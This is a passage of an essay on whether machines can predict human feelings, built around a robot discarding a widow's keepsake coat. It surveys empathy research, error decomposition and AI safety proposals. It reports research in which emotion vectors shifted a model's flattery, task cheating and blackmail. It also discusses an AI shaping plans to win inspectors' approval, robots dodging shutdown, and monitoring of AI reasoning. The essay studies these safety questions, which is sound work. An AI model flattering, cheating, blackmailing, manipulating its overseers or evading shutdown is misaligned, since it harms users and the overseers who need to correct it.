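Yudkowsky accepts much of simulation theory as an account of how humans understand each other. In *Sympathetic Minds* he argues that if people had to build a theory of other minds from scratch, as physicists did with gravity, they would not find good hypotheses within a lifetime. He says they can predict each other only because their brains are so similar. He thinks an AI could instead use a separate model of the person, without becoming like them, because a program, unlike a brain, can quickly shift its computing power from one job to another.

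This answers the claim that prediction must involve feeling, but it doesn't explain where the separate model would come from. Language models have since provided one way to get it, by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. In an interview with APS, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the result to averaging many people's guesses of a cow's weight, which cancels out individual errors. He describes a chatbot's supportive reply as a synthesis of human empathy.

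Montemayor and colleagues insist that empathy concerns how a particular person feels. A robot that relied on the average of what bereaved people have written would be wrong about a woman who was relieved when her husband died, and it would need facts about her marriage to correct its prediction. The neighbour would need those facts too, because the memory of her own mother's glasses would also lead her to expect grief.

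Psychopathy is the usual example of knowing what people feel without sharing it. Montemayor and colleagues describe psychopathic patients as very good at cognitive empathy but completely lacking the remorse that goes with emotional empathy, and they worry that AI could turn out the same way. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this account in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. He points out that psychopaths also tend to have blunted emotions in general, poor self-control and trouble learning from punishment. If he is right, psychopathy is a broader disorder of emotion and learning, so it is a poor model of a mind that lacks only emotional empathy.

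Studies of patients with brain lesions separate affective from cognitive empathy more clearly. In 2009 Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues compared people with damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. Damage to the inferior frontal gyrus mainly impaired affective empathy, and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex mainly impaired cognitive empathy. The two abilities therefore depend on at least partly different brain systems.

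Even so, every one of these patients has been hurt, frightened or disappointed, and may rely on those memories when predicting how others will feel. The lesion evidence shows that a person can work out a feeling without sharing it at that moment, but not that a system which has never felt anything could do so. Only tests on such systems can settle that, and their forecasts can be checked without first deciding what the systems are like inside.

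### Whether concern would arise by itself

If a machine can know what people feel without sharing it, its designers may have to add concern for them separately. Millidge thinks some concern could arise without being designed in, when the value a learner gives to its own states extends to similar states in others. An animal cannot experience every situation in advance, so its brain must learn a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a new situation will be from its resemblance to earlier ones. Storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would be wasteful, so the brain represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways.

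As evidence, he mentions rats that will not pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. He also cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded to the pain of both sides and then suppressed their response to the other side's pain. He takes this as a sign that empathy comes first and people learn to inhibit it.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that a learner would soon correct this spillover. He extends his tofu-and-feta example by comparing eating tofu himself with his friend Ahmed eating it. When Ahmed eats, Byrnes tastes nothing and stays hungry, so his brain has enough evidence to value the two events separately. He accepts that a baby who likes hugs might feel good about someone else's hug, but doubts the effect would last five minutes.

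A toy calculation shows what Millidge and Byrnes each get right. Suppose a learner predicts a reward of *a* + *b* when it gets a hug and *a* when someone else does, so *a* counts no matter who gets the hug. Its own hugs give a reward of 1. If both weights start at zero and it learns only from its own hugs by gradient descent (small repeated corrections that reduce its error), both weights rise to ½. It then expects a reward of ½ from a stranger's hug, as Millidge predicts. But when it watches strangers hug, it gets no reward, and each error lowers *a*. With enough experience of both kinds, *a* goes to 0 and *b* to 1, as Byrnes predicts.

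In the comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes wondered whether regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, could preserve some of the spillover. In the toy case it can. Suppose that the learner sees both kinds of hug equally often and minimises

(*a* + *b* − 1)² + *a*² + *λ*(*a*² + *b*²).

Then *a* = *λ* / [(1 + *λ*)² + *λ*], or about 0.08 when *λ* is 0.1. In the earlier scoring example, any weight above 0.00625 on the widow's distress was enough for the robot to keep the coat, so it would have kept it with a weight of 0.08. It would still have given up the coat for a large enough gain, and the leftover weight shrinks as the penalty weakens relative to the evidence.

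Byrnes's stronger argument is that human adults keep their empathy, and that people submit to torture and turn their lives upside down because of it. If learning tends to remove the spillover, something else must maintain it, and he suspects a mechanism that evolved to do so. Evidence from rats doesn't settle whether he is right, because rats have both a learned reward model and a long evolutionary history as social animals. Millidge agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect in an AI. He now presents it as a starting point that designers could deliberately strengthen, which in practice brings him fairly close to Byrnes.

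They also agree that a capable learner naturally comes to model other people's minds, with or without concern for them. Neither needs to assume that the learner feels anything, because "concern" in this dispute means only a weight, like the *w* in the scoring example.

### Emotion representations inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it deals with emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" or "calm", and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal space an emotion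 vector. They then removed from each vector the components that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The emotion vectors respond to what a situation means, even when the text contains no emotional words. In one test message, a person wrote that their dog had died that morning after fourteen years and that they didn't know what to do with all his things. The message never mentioned sadness, but it activated the "sad" vector. In another test, the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller for back pain, from safe to dangerous, and the activity of the emotion vectors changed with it. These results count against the idea that such a model only sorts the words people use about feelings.

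The vectors also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Other experiments changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or used blackmail. The vectors came from stories about invented characters, yet they changed the model's choices in its own role as assistant. The model therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to represent characters' emotions and to make its own choices, much as simulation theory says people do.

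None of this shows that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so. They call these states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion. They found no lasting pattern of activity that corresponds to a mood of the assistant's. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whoever has it. Representing frustration helps a model predict what a frustrated customer will write next, so one would expect training to produce such vectors whether or not the model feels anything. The experiment is therefore little evidence either way. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from a Stanford neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether the results can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

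### The same words from a machine

Perry's claim about worth is the easiest to test, because a researcher can keep the words the same and change only who is named as the author. Rubin, Li and colleagues did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations from their lives and received AI-written replies labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), the difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and some people chose to wait days or weeks for a human reply. People also valued replies labeled as human less if they suspected that AI had helped.

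The quality of the text cannot explain these differences, because people often prefer the machine's text when they don't know its source. The University of Toronto paper *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* reports that participants rated AI replies above those of trained crisis responders, and that their preference shifted when they learned who had written each reply.

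People in these studies respond to who they believe wrote the reply. Everyone in the nine studies received machine-written replies, and those who believed a human had written them got the full benefit. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, conclude that Perry's objection rests on an attitude that may change. They cite an experiment in which people led to believe that a chatbot had caring motives found it more empathetic, especially if it was more sophisticated. They also imagine an AI devoted to one person instead of giving everyone equal attention. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a co-author of the Toronto work, also thinks the bias against AI may fade.

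Tagesson and Stenseke's reply to Perry's point about effort is weaker. They mention a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug members of an opposing group. The study concerned the beliefs of people who give empathy, and did not test whether a hug means less to someone who knows that it took no effort.

Perry has since proposed, in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), that people value empathy partly as information about how close someone is to them and whether that person will stand by them later. In a conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), she reported experiments in which the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived. On this account, the sender's feelings matter less than one might expect. A cousin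 who feels little but drives two hours to sit with the widow gives her evidence that he will support her later. The robot will be in the house tomorrow whatever it thinks of her, so she learns nothing from its kind words about whether it will stay.

### Which version survives

None of these arguments shows that a predictor must, in principle, have feelings to predict them accurately. People may well predict feelings by having them, but the information in a feeling might also be available by other means. It is still plausible that someone who has grieved needs fewer facts to guess well about grief.

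The claim about care holds if it is about motive rather than feeling. Montemayor and colleagues are right that knowing what a person feels does not make someone want to help. But they also say that the helper needs no special inner experience, and wanting what is good for a person is different from being able to grieve. Whether a machine could have such a motive depends on its objectives and training.

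Perry's claim about the worth of being understood is the best supported, though the evidence covers what people value now and comes mostly from written messages. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the importance of empathic abilities depends on the job, and the same is true of being understood. In therapy or care for chronic illness, feeling cared for may be part of the treatment. The coat robot's task was simpler, and the widow would not have minded that it felt nothing if it had left the coat on the hook. Its lack of feeling would matter more if it apologised afterwards, because the same words would probably comfort her more coming from her son. A machine that could predict feelings well would take that into account and call him.

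## The view that too little can be known about any one person

Calling the son helps only if he and his mother are on speaking terms. If they fell out at the funeral, his arrival could make her evening worse, and a robot with no record of that could not deduce the quarrel from the coat, however well it reasoned. On this view, the main obstacle to predicting feelings is missing information, which more intelligence cannot supply. Its supporters can accept that beliefs and wishes determine emotions, and that a machine needs no feelings to work out what someone will feel, but they doubt that it will ever know enough about one person to do so reliably.

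### Error that better reasoning cannot remove

Let *Y* be how distressed a person turns out to be, *X* everything the machine knows about her and her situation, and *f*(*X*) its forecast. Statisticians split the expected squared error of the forecast into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(E[*Y* | *X*] − *f*(*X*))²].

The term E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] is the irreducible error. When the machine has the same information about a group of people, it has to give them all the same forecast, although they will not all feel the same. The irreducible error is the variance of their feelings around their group's average, and it remains even if every forecast is the best possible. The rest is the model's own error, which measures how far its forecasts are from the true group averages. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and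 colleagues, 2023) calls this learning error. More examples or a better method can reduce it.

Suppose a robot cannot tell ten widows apart. Each has a man's coat in the hall, and losing it would cause five of them a distress of 8 and the other five a distress of 2. The best single forecast is 5, which is wrong by 3 for every widow, so the irreducible mean squared error is 9. A robot that forecasts 6 has squared errors of 4 and 16, which average 10. A cleverer robot could remove the extra 1, but reducing the 9 would require a new fact, such as which widows still talk to the coat.

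Hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected up to the age of nine, and the best model explained only 19% of the variance. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families of such children to find the sources of the error that no model could remove using the same data. Some causes came after the surveys. One boy's grades collapsed during a term when he attended school online from the basement and played video games there. Other causes were missing from the surveys, such as an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school. Some answer options were also too coarse. A girl whose mother sometimes threw her out of the house had ticked "not very close", the lowest option, so she looked the same in the data as children with much milder troubles.

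More data does not always help. Data on more people lets a machine estimate group averages better but leaves the irreducible error unchanged. Adding facts about each person lowers that error, but the machine then has to learn what each combination of facts means, and thirty yes-or-no facts already give over a billion combinations. Unless an expert can say in advance which facts matter, the model's own error may grow faster than the irreducible error shrinks.

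### Weak correlations and long chains

A correlation that seems reasonably strong across many people may barely improve the prediction for one of them. If a model explains a share *R*² of the variance, its typical error is √(1 − *R*²) times the error of guessing the average for everyone.

| Share of variance explained | Correlation between forecast and outcome | Typical error, compared with guessing the average |
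|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 89% |
| 37% | 0.61 | 79% |
| 75% | 0.87 | 50% |
| 96% | 0.98 | 20% |

If guessing the average misses people's distress by 2 points on a ten-point scale, a model that explains 20% of the variance still misses by about 1.8. If the scores are normally distributed, that model will correctly pick the more distressed of two random people about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 37% row matches the best result in *EmoHarbor*, where the judge had already read the whole conversation. To halve the error, a model would have to explain 75% of the variance.

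Indirect harm is even harder to forecast, because it depends on several steps in a row. To foresee that the widow's friend will turn down a robot of his own, the machine must predict that the coat matters to her, that she will blame the robot, that she will tell him, that he will take her side, and that he will then cancel his order. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, it gets all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To have an even chance of getting all five right, it would need about 87% accuracy at each step.

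The assumption of independence matters a lot. If the machine's mistakes all came from one misjudgement, such as taking the widow for an easy-going person, they would tend to occur together, and the machine could get the whole chain right up to 80% of the time. The robot could also prevent this harm without foreseeing it, because getting the first step right is enough for it to leave the coat on the hook.

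### What behaviour leaves open about wishes

Even a machine that could predict everything a person does might not be able to infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call a person's complete pattern of behaviour her policy, π. The policy results from a reward function *R*, which describes what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The machine is given π and has to find a planner and a reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π.

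Any reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce the same behaviour. When the widow rehangs the coat after the decorators leave, she may treasure it and be acting sensibly. She may instead hate it and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and act from habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation. Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the machine already knows her whole policy.

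Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. A program describing a woman who hates the coat and acts against her own wishes is hardly longer than one describing a woman who loves it and acts on her wishes, since it only reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward. A program describing a woman who wants nothing is simpler still, because it needs no description of her wishes or biases. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. They conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's wishes or reasoning that it cannot get from observation alone.

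Despite this result, a machine could still predict that she will cry, shout and send the robot back, because the competing accounts agree about everything she will do. But it could not tell from her behaviour whether any of this is bad for her. In the earlier scoring example, it could predict her reaction without knowing whether that reaction belongs in *D*, the distress the robot should avoid.

Armstrong has also described how a wrong assumption might survive years of study. He imagines an alien whose species is sincere when emotional in public but not when calm in private, and who assumes that people are the same. She finds plenty of support for this, because people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then act as if the praise were sincere. If someone calmly corrects her in private, she discounts it. If people then stage emotional corrections in public, these sound forced,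 so she adds a rule for ignoring them too.

The alien struggles because she has no trustworthy examples to start from. Human writing contains many descriptions of people as happy, disappointed or fooling themselves, so a machine trained on it has something like the labels she lacks. The machine still needs some basis for judging which descriptions are accurate. Armstrong leaves open whether this would take a few simple assumptions or many subtle ones.

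### Faces as evidence

A robot could try to make up for missing facts by watching people's faces. Software that does this usually relies on the idea that people scowl when angry, pout when sad and so on, reliably enough for an observer to read the emotion from the face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls this the common view.

Their review cites a meta-analysis by Duran and Fernandez-Dols of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional events, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expected face correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion. That is better than chance, but by the arithmetic above it leaves the typical error at about 95% of its original size. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the smile that supposedly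 marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

A robot also needs data on how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* quotes Barrett as saying that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, but also scowl when concentrating. If they scowled 10% of the time when not angry, a scowl would multiply the odds of anger by 2.5, but if they scowled 25% of that time, it would be no evidence of anger. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report how often people make a face without the matching emotion. The earlier calculation with the widow's flinch assumed that the reaction was four times as likely for a keepsake, but a real robot would have little basis for such a number.

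Some researchers have relied on posed faces, which match the stereotypes better than spontaneous ones do. But in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, even actors responding to detailed scenarios portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Barrett and colleagues think that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on context, not that faces carry no information. A robot that already knew about the coat would therefore learn more from the widow's face than one that did not.

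### What the law lets a machine observe

The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its *Recital 44* (2024) gives two main reasons for the ban. One is the imbalance of power in relationships such as that between an employer and an employee. The other is the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence on faces by the same criteria.

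The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so a system may still infer emotions from written text. Detecting pain or tiredness does not count as inferring an emotion. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call centre, which may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, although the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'.

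A household robot that reads its owner's face would therefore usually fall outside the ban. The Act classes such systems as high-risk, and the European Commission says strict obligations will apply to them from 2 December 2027. But the Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" as any space where people work, so it might be illegal for the robot to also read the emotions of a carer working in the widow's home.

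Data protection law adds other limits. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in people's voices. These rules mostly restrict the kind of evidence that Barrett and colleagues found weak. Knowing that the coat had belonged to the widow's dead husband would have saved it, and the AI Act does not stop a robot from using that fact. But to find it out for itself, the robot might have had to read her letters or listen to her telephone calls. Many owners would rather have a robot that knows less about them, and they would have to accept the resulting forecasting errors.

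### Averages, shared psychology and better data

Critics of this view point out that a machine can predict averages even when it cannot predict individuals, just as a robot manufacturer can estimate how many owners will lose something they treasured but not which ones. Lundberg and colleagues likewise note that researchers can estimate group averages well even when members differ greatly.

Faces are a good example. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed people's reactions to 2,185 emotional videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling "with remarkable accuracy", although individuals varied widely. This is compatible with the weak correlations that Barrett and colleagues report. If 100 people felt the same thing and each face correlated with the feeling at 0.32, with independent noise, the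 average of their faces would correlate with it at about 0.96. Such averages can help a designer choose a sensible default for every robot, but they help the widow only if that default suits her.

A second reply is that people share much of their psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give this some support when they observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, which means that people must share normative assumptions. The low *R*² figures can also mislead, because *R*² measures how well a model explains the differences between people. If nearly every widow would feel a distress of about 8 on losing such a coat, a robot that forecast 8 for all of them would explain none of the differences but still be about right for nearly all of them.

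How alike people are depends on what the machine has to predict. It is much easier to predict whether the widow will be upset this evening than whether she will trust a robot next spring. Lundberg and colleagues expect poor predictions of most life outcomes but allow that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be an exception.

The third reply is that a machine may have far more data about someone than her friends do. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that an error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of information. They distinguish epistemic error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from true randomness and which no data could remove. Nobody can tell how much of today's error is epistemic and how much is aleatoric, so a failed forecast doesn't establish whether better data would make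 a person predictable.

The content of the data may matter more than the amount. Lundberg and colleagues warn that the records held by companies and governments may be less useful for prediction than survey answers. Their interviews also did not turn up a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. Different things mattered in each family. In one case, a landlord built a gym in the basement for his tenants' son. Friends tend to know such things, but a robot might see the coat hanging in the hall every day for ten years and never hear whose it was. Language models can at least read diaries and letters, which do not have to fit a questionnaire. Yan and Rahal mention children's autobiographical essays as one of the newer sources that improve predictions.

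### Premises that need evidence

The error decomposition, the multiplication of probabilities and the proof that any wishes can fit a person's behaviour are mathematics, but the claim that irreducible error is *large* for feelings is empirical. The difficulty of predicting school grades six years ahead is weak evidence for it, because much more can happen in six years than between the refuse lorry's visit and the widow's return. To measure the irreducible error, researchers would have to find people who look alike in a machine's records and see how differently they react to the same kind of loss. With detailed records they would find hardly any exact matches, so their estimate would depend on which differences they ignored.

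To test the chain argument, researchers would have to measure how often a machine gets each step right and whether its mistakes occur together. To test the reply about richer data, they would have to compare forecasts of the same person's reactions, made before the event by a close friend and by a machine with the household's records. The machine should use only data the person would let it keep, since a forecast based on her private letters would be little guide to how well a robot she would accept in her house could predict her reactions.

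## The view that machines should ask people or avoid modelling their minds

The widow might accept a robot in her house that knows very little about her. Such a robot could have saved the coat by leaving it on the hook and asking her when she came home. It could also have followed a rule against destroying anything it cannot replace, which requires no understanding of her psychology. Both approaches appeal to people who distrust detailed models of human minds, either because such a model may be wrong or because an accurate one may be dangerous.

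### Machines that do not model minds

Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. Its designers prevent it from modelling minds, except with an approved set of models, so it might understand materials and technology extremely well but know almost nothing about psychology. According to the entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, such an AI would be less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

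Building an AI that avoids modelling people would be hard, because it would have to notice whenever it began to model a person, even indirectly, by modelling something that people partly affect. In the widow's hallway, that would include nearly everything, because she put it there. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, but they could not keep up if it proposed one every second. A commenter beneath the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety, and adds that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has a deeper flaw.

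Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* for more research on powerful AI that works without models of humans, alongside research on AI that uses them. Their first concern is that such models make a machine's work harder to check. They imagine inspectors reviewing an AI's plans for a city's transit system. If the AI models transport but not the inspectors, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. But if it also models what they approve of, a plan may look good only because the AI designed it to win their approval.

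Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the AI's possible designs are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one in three. If the AI can make its bad designs look good enough that inspectors approve 80% of them, the probability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or one in nine. Building the AI without models of people does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep correcting a system until its output looks right will also tend to select output that looks right but is wrong.

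Their other reasons concern what happens when something goes wrong:

- **Bugs.** If a programming error reverses the sign of an AI's objective, an AI that was supposed to solve puzzles will fail at puzzles, but one that was supposed to satisfy people will work to make them miserable. An AI that accurately represents people's values also gives criminals something to threaten.
- **Manipulation.** A good psychological model reveals what mistakes people make and how they will respond to different behaviour, which makes them much easier to manipulate.
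- **Mind crime.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for mistreating beings that exist only inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a grieving woman might itself be capable of grief.
- **Unexpected agents.** People pursue goals, so a system that models them may develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

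Garrabrant later put more weight on a reason that is not in the essay. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, he said that people checking an AI's internal workings might learn to tell its thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. He was much less hopeful that they could tell whether an AI was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. If he is right, the safest approach is to keep AIs from modelling people at all.

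### What such a machine would lack

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear how to use a machine without human models well. An AI that could prove any theorem might still not know which theorems would improve people's lives. Human models are also hard to keep out, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who designed it. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may be the best method.

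Shah accepts much of their reasoning but thinks these difficulties are decisive. He measures what a machine knows about its task in bits, where each bit halves the number of behaviours it might adopt. If the hallway holds forty objects and the robot can keep or discard each one, it can leave the hallway in 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways. Identifying the one the widow wants takes 40 bits, and a general preference for small changes supplies only a few. A machine that has most of those bits already understands her fairly well, whether or not its designers meant it to model people.

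He also doubts that developers could leave out human models without falling behind, unless one developer had a commanding lead or the whole world agreed to hold back. Human oversight creates another difficulty. In the 2021 conversation, Shah came to agree that people who supervise a system's reasoning as well as its results give it more information about themselves. He still expects such supervision to make AI safer overall. However, he would rather see AI developed for physics and engineering than for sales and marketing.

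Some experimental work supports his view that useful machines need to model people. In *Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them* (2019), Shah and Micah Carroll tested whether agents that train by playing against themselves can work well with people in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where players must coordinate closely. Even a naive model of human players significantly improved how well the agents played with people.

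Since then, AI development has mostly gone the way that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. They expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learn from human text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion vectors in one of them. Designers can still choose to leave a model of humans out of a robot vacuum cleaner, but they can hardly keep one out of a household robot built around a language model. They can, however, restrict how the robot uses it.

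### Whether an impact penalty would save the coat

A robot that did not model feelings might still spare the coat if it avoided large or irreversible changes. An impact measure puts a number on how much an action changes the world, and designers subtract that number from the robot's reward for its task. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the robot's total reward at each step is

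*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable *β*, the robot will walk around a vase instead of through it but will still break eggs for an omelette, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty. The measure of change, called relative reachability, is

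*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

The sum runs over all |*S*| possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the robot can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly and immediately). The penalty is the average loss of reachability, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives both the same maximum penalty.

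The results also depend on the baseline against which the robot's effects are measured. If the baseline is the world as the robot first found it, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the robot, the robot has a reason to undo its own good work. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robot rewarded for rescuing things people threw out by mistake. It rescues a vase, collects the reward and then disposes of the vase. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

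That comparison can miss delayed effects, however. When the robot bags the coat, it changes very little, since anyone could take the coat out again. By the time the lorry drives off with the coat, it would be lost even if the robot did nothing, so the robot gets no penalty for the loss. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen after each action if the robot then did nothing. The robot would need to know when the lorry comes, but it would not need to know anything about the widow.

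The method of Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation, considers goals instead of states. It gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some other goal it might have had. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of type *i* that the robot could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · [Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|] / [Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)],

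where *R* is the reward for its task. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because a robot that dodges being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. In one small simulated world, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent the side effect. The explanation offered by Turner and colleagues is that an action which hurts many goals probably also hurts the one that the designers should have specified.

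A toy example shows how each method would treat the coat. A hallway contains newspapers, an umbrella and a coat. Each is either still in the house or gone for good, so there are eight possible states. The robot throws them out in that order. The example assumes that time does not matter, that the auxiliary rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 for each state, and that the robot can aim for the best state it can still reach. The highest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

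| Thrown out | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Coat | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Both methods flag the coat, but they also flag the newspapers and the umbrella. An object's penalty depends on when the robot clears it, not on what it means to anyone. If the robot had started with the coat, the coat would have had the penalties in the top row. If clearing each object earns the same reward, no setting of *β* or *λ* will make the robot spare the coat and discard the newspapers in every order. It will sometimes throw out the coat or refuse to clear the hallway.

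The result also depends on how the designers describe a state. If the description records only that a man's coat hangs on the hook, the robot can restore the original state by buying another coat. If it identifies every object individually, neither the coat nor yesterday's newspaper can be replaced. The robot needs information about people to know that the difference between two similar coats matters and the difference between two copies of a newspaper does not.

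Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That would work for the coat if the feedback covered it, but the weights would then be a human model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to use scores from any evaluator. The same objection applies, since an evaluator that could pick out the coat would need some knowledge of widows.

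Many actions also affect people's feelings without causing any physical loss. The robot could upset the son by repeating something his mother had said about him, without moving a single object in the house. Impact measures can therefore protect people from some harms that no one foresaw, but they cannot replace a model of feelings. They also need a lot of computation. Exact relative reachability is impractical for anything more complicated than a small grid world.

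### Staying uncertain and asking

Russell would let a machine learn about people but keep it unsure of what it has learned. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he set out three principles: a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them from people's choices. He also expected it to learn from written and filmed records of people, so his proposal conflicts directly with the attempt to keep human models out of machines.

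Researchers study this idea with assistance games, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The robot starts with probabilities for the person's possible goals and revises them as it watches her. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier experiments mostly allowed about ten possible goals or fewer, and scales the approach to about 10⁴⁰⁰.

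*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version that closely matches the coat case. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and let the person stop it. Suppose that clearing away junk gains 1, discarding a keepsake loses 200, interrupting the widow to ask loses 0.5, and 2% of such coats are keepsakes. If the widow always answers correctly, the three options compare as follows.

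| The robot's choice | If the coat is junk (98%) | If it is a keepsake (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it out | 1 | −200 | −3.02 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.48 |

Asking is best even though the coat is almost certainly junk. If *p* is the probability that the coat is a keepsake, asking beats throwing it out when 200*p* exceeds 0.5 and beats leaving it when 1 − *p* exceeds 0.5, so the robot should ask whenever *p* is between 0.25% and 50%. It should still ask at the 38% it could have inferred from the clues in the hallway. At the 71% it would have reached after seeing the widow flinch, it should leave the coat alone without asking.

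Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general point. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person and π(*U*) the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. Before counting the cost of asking, the advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

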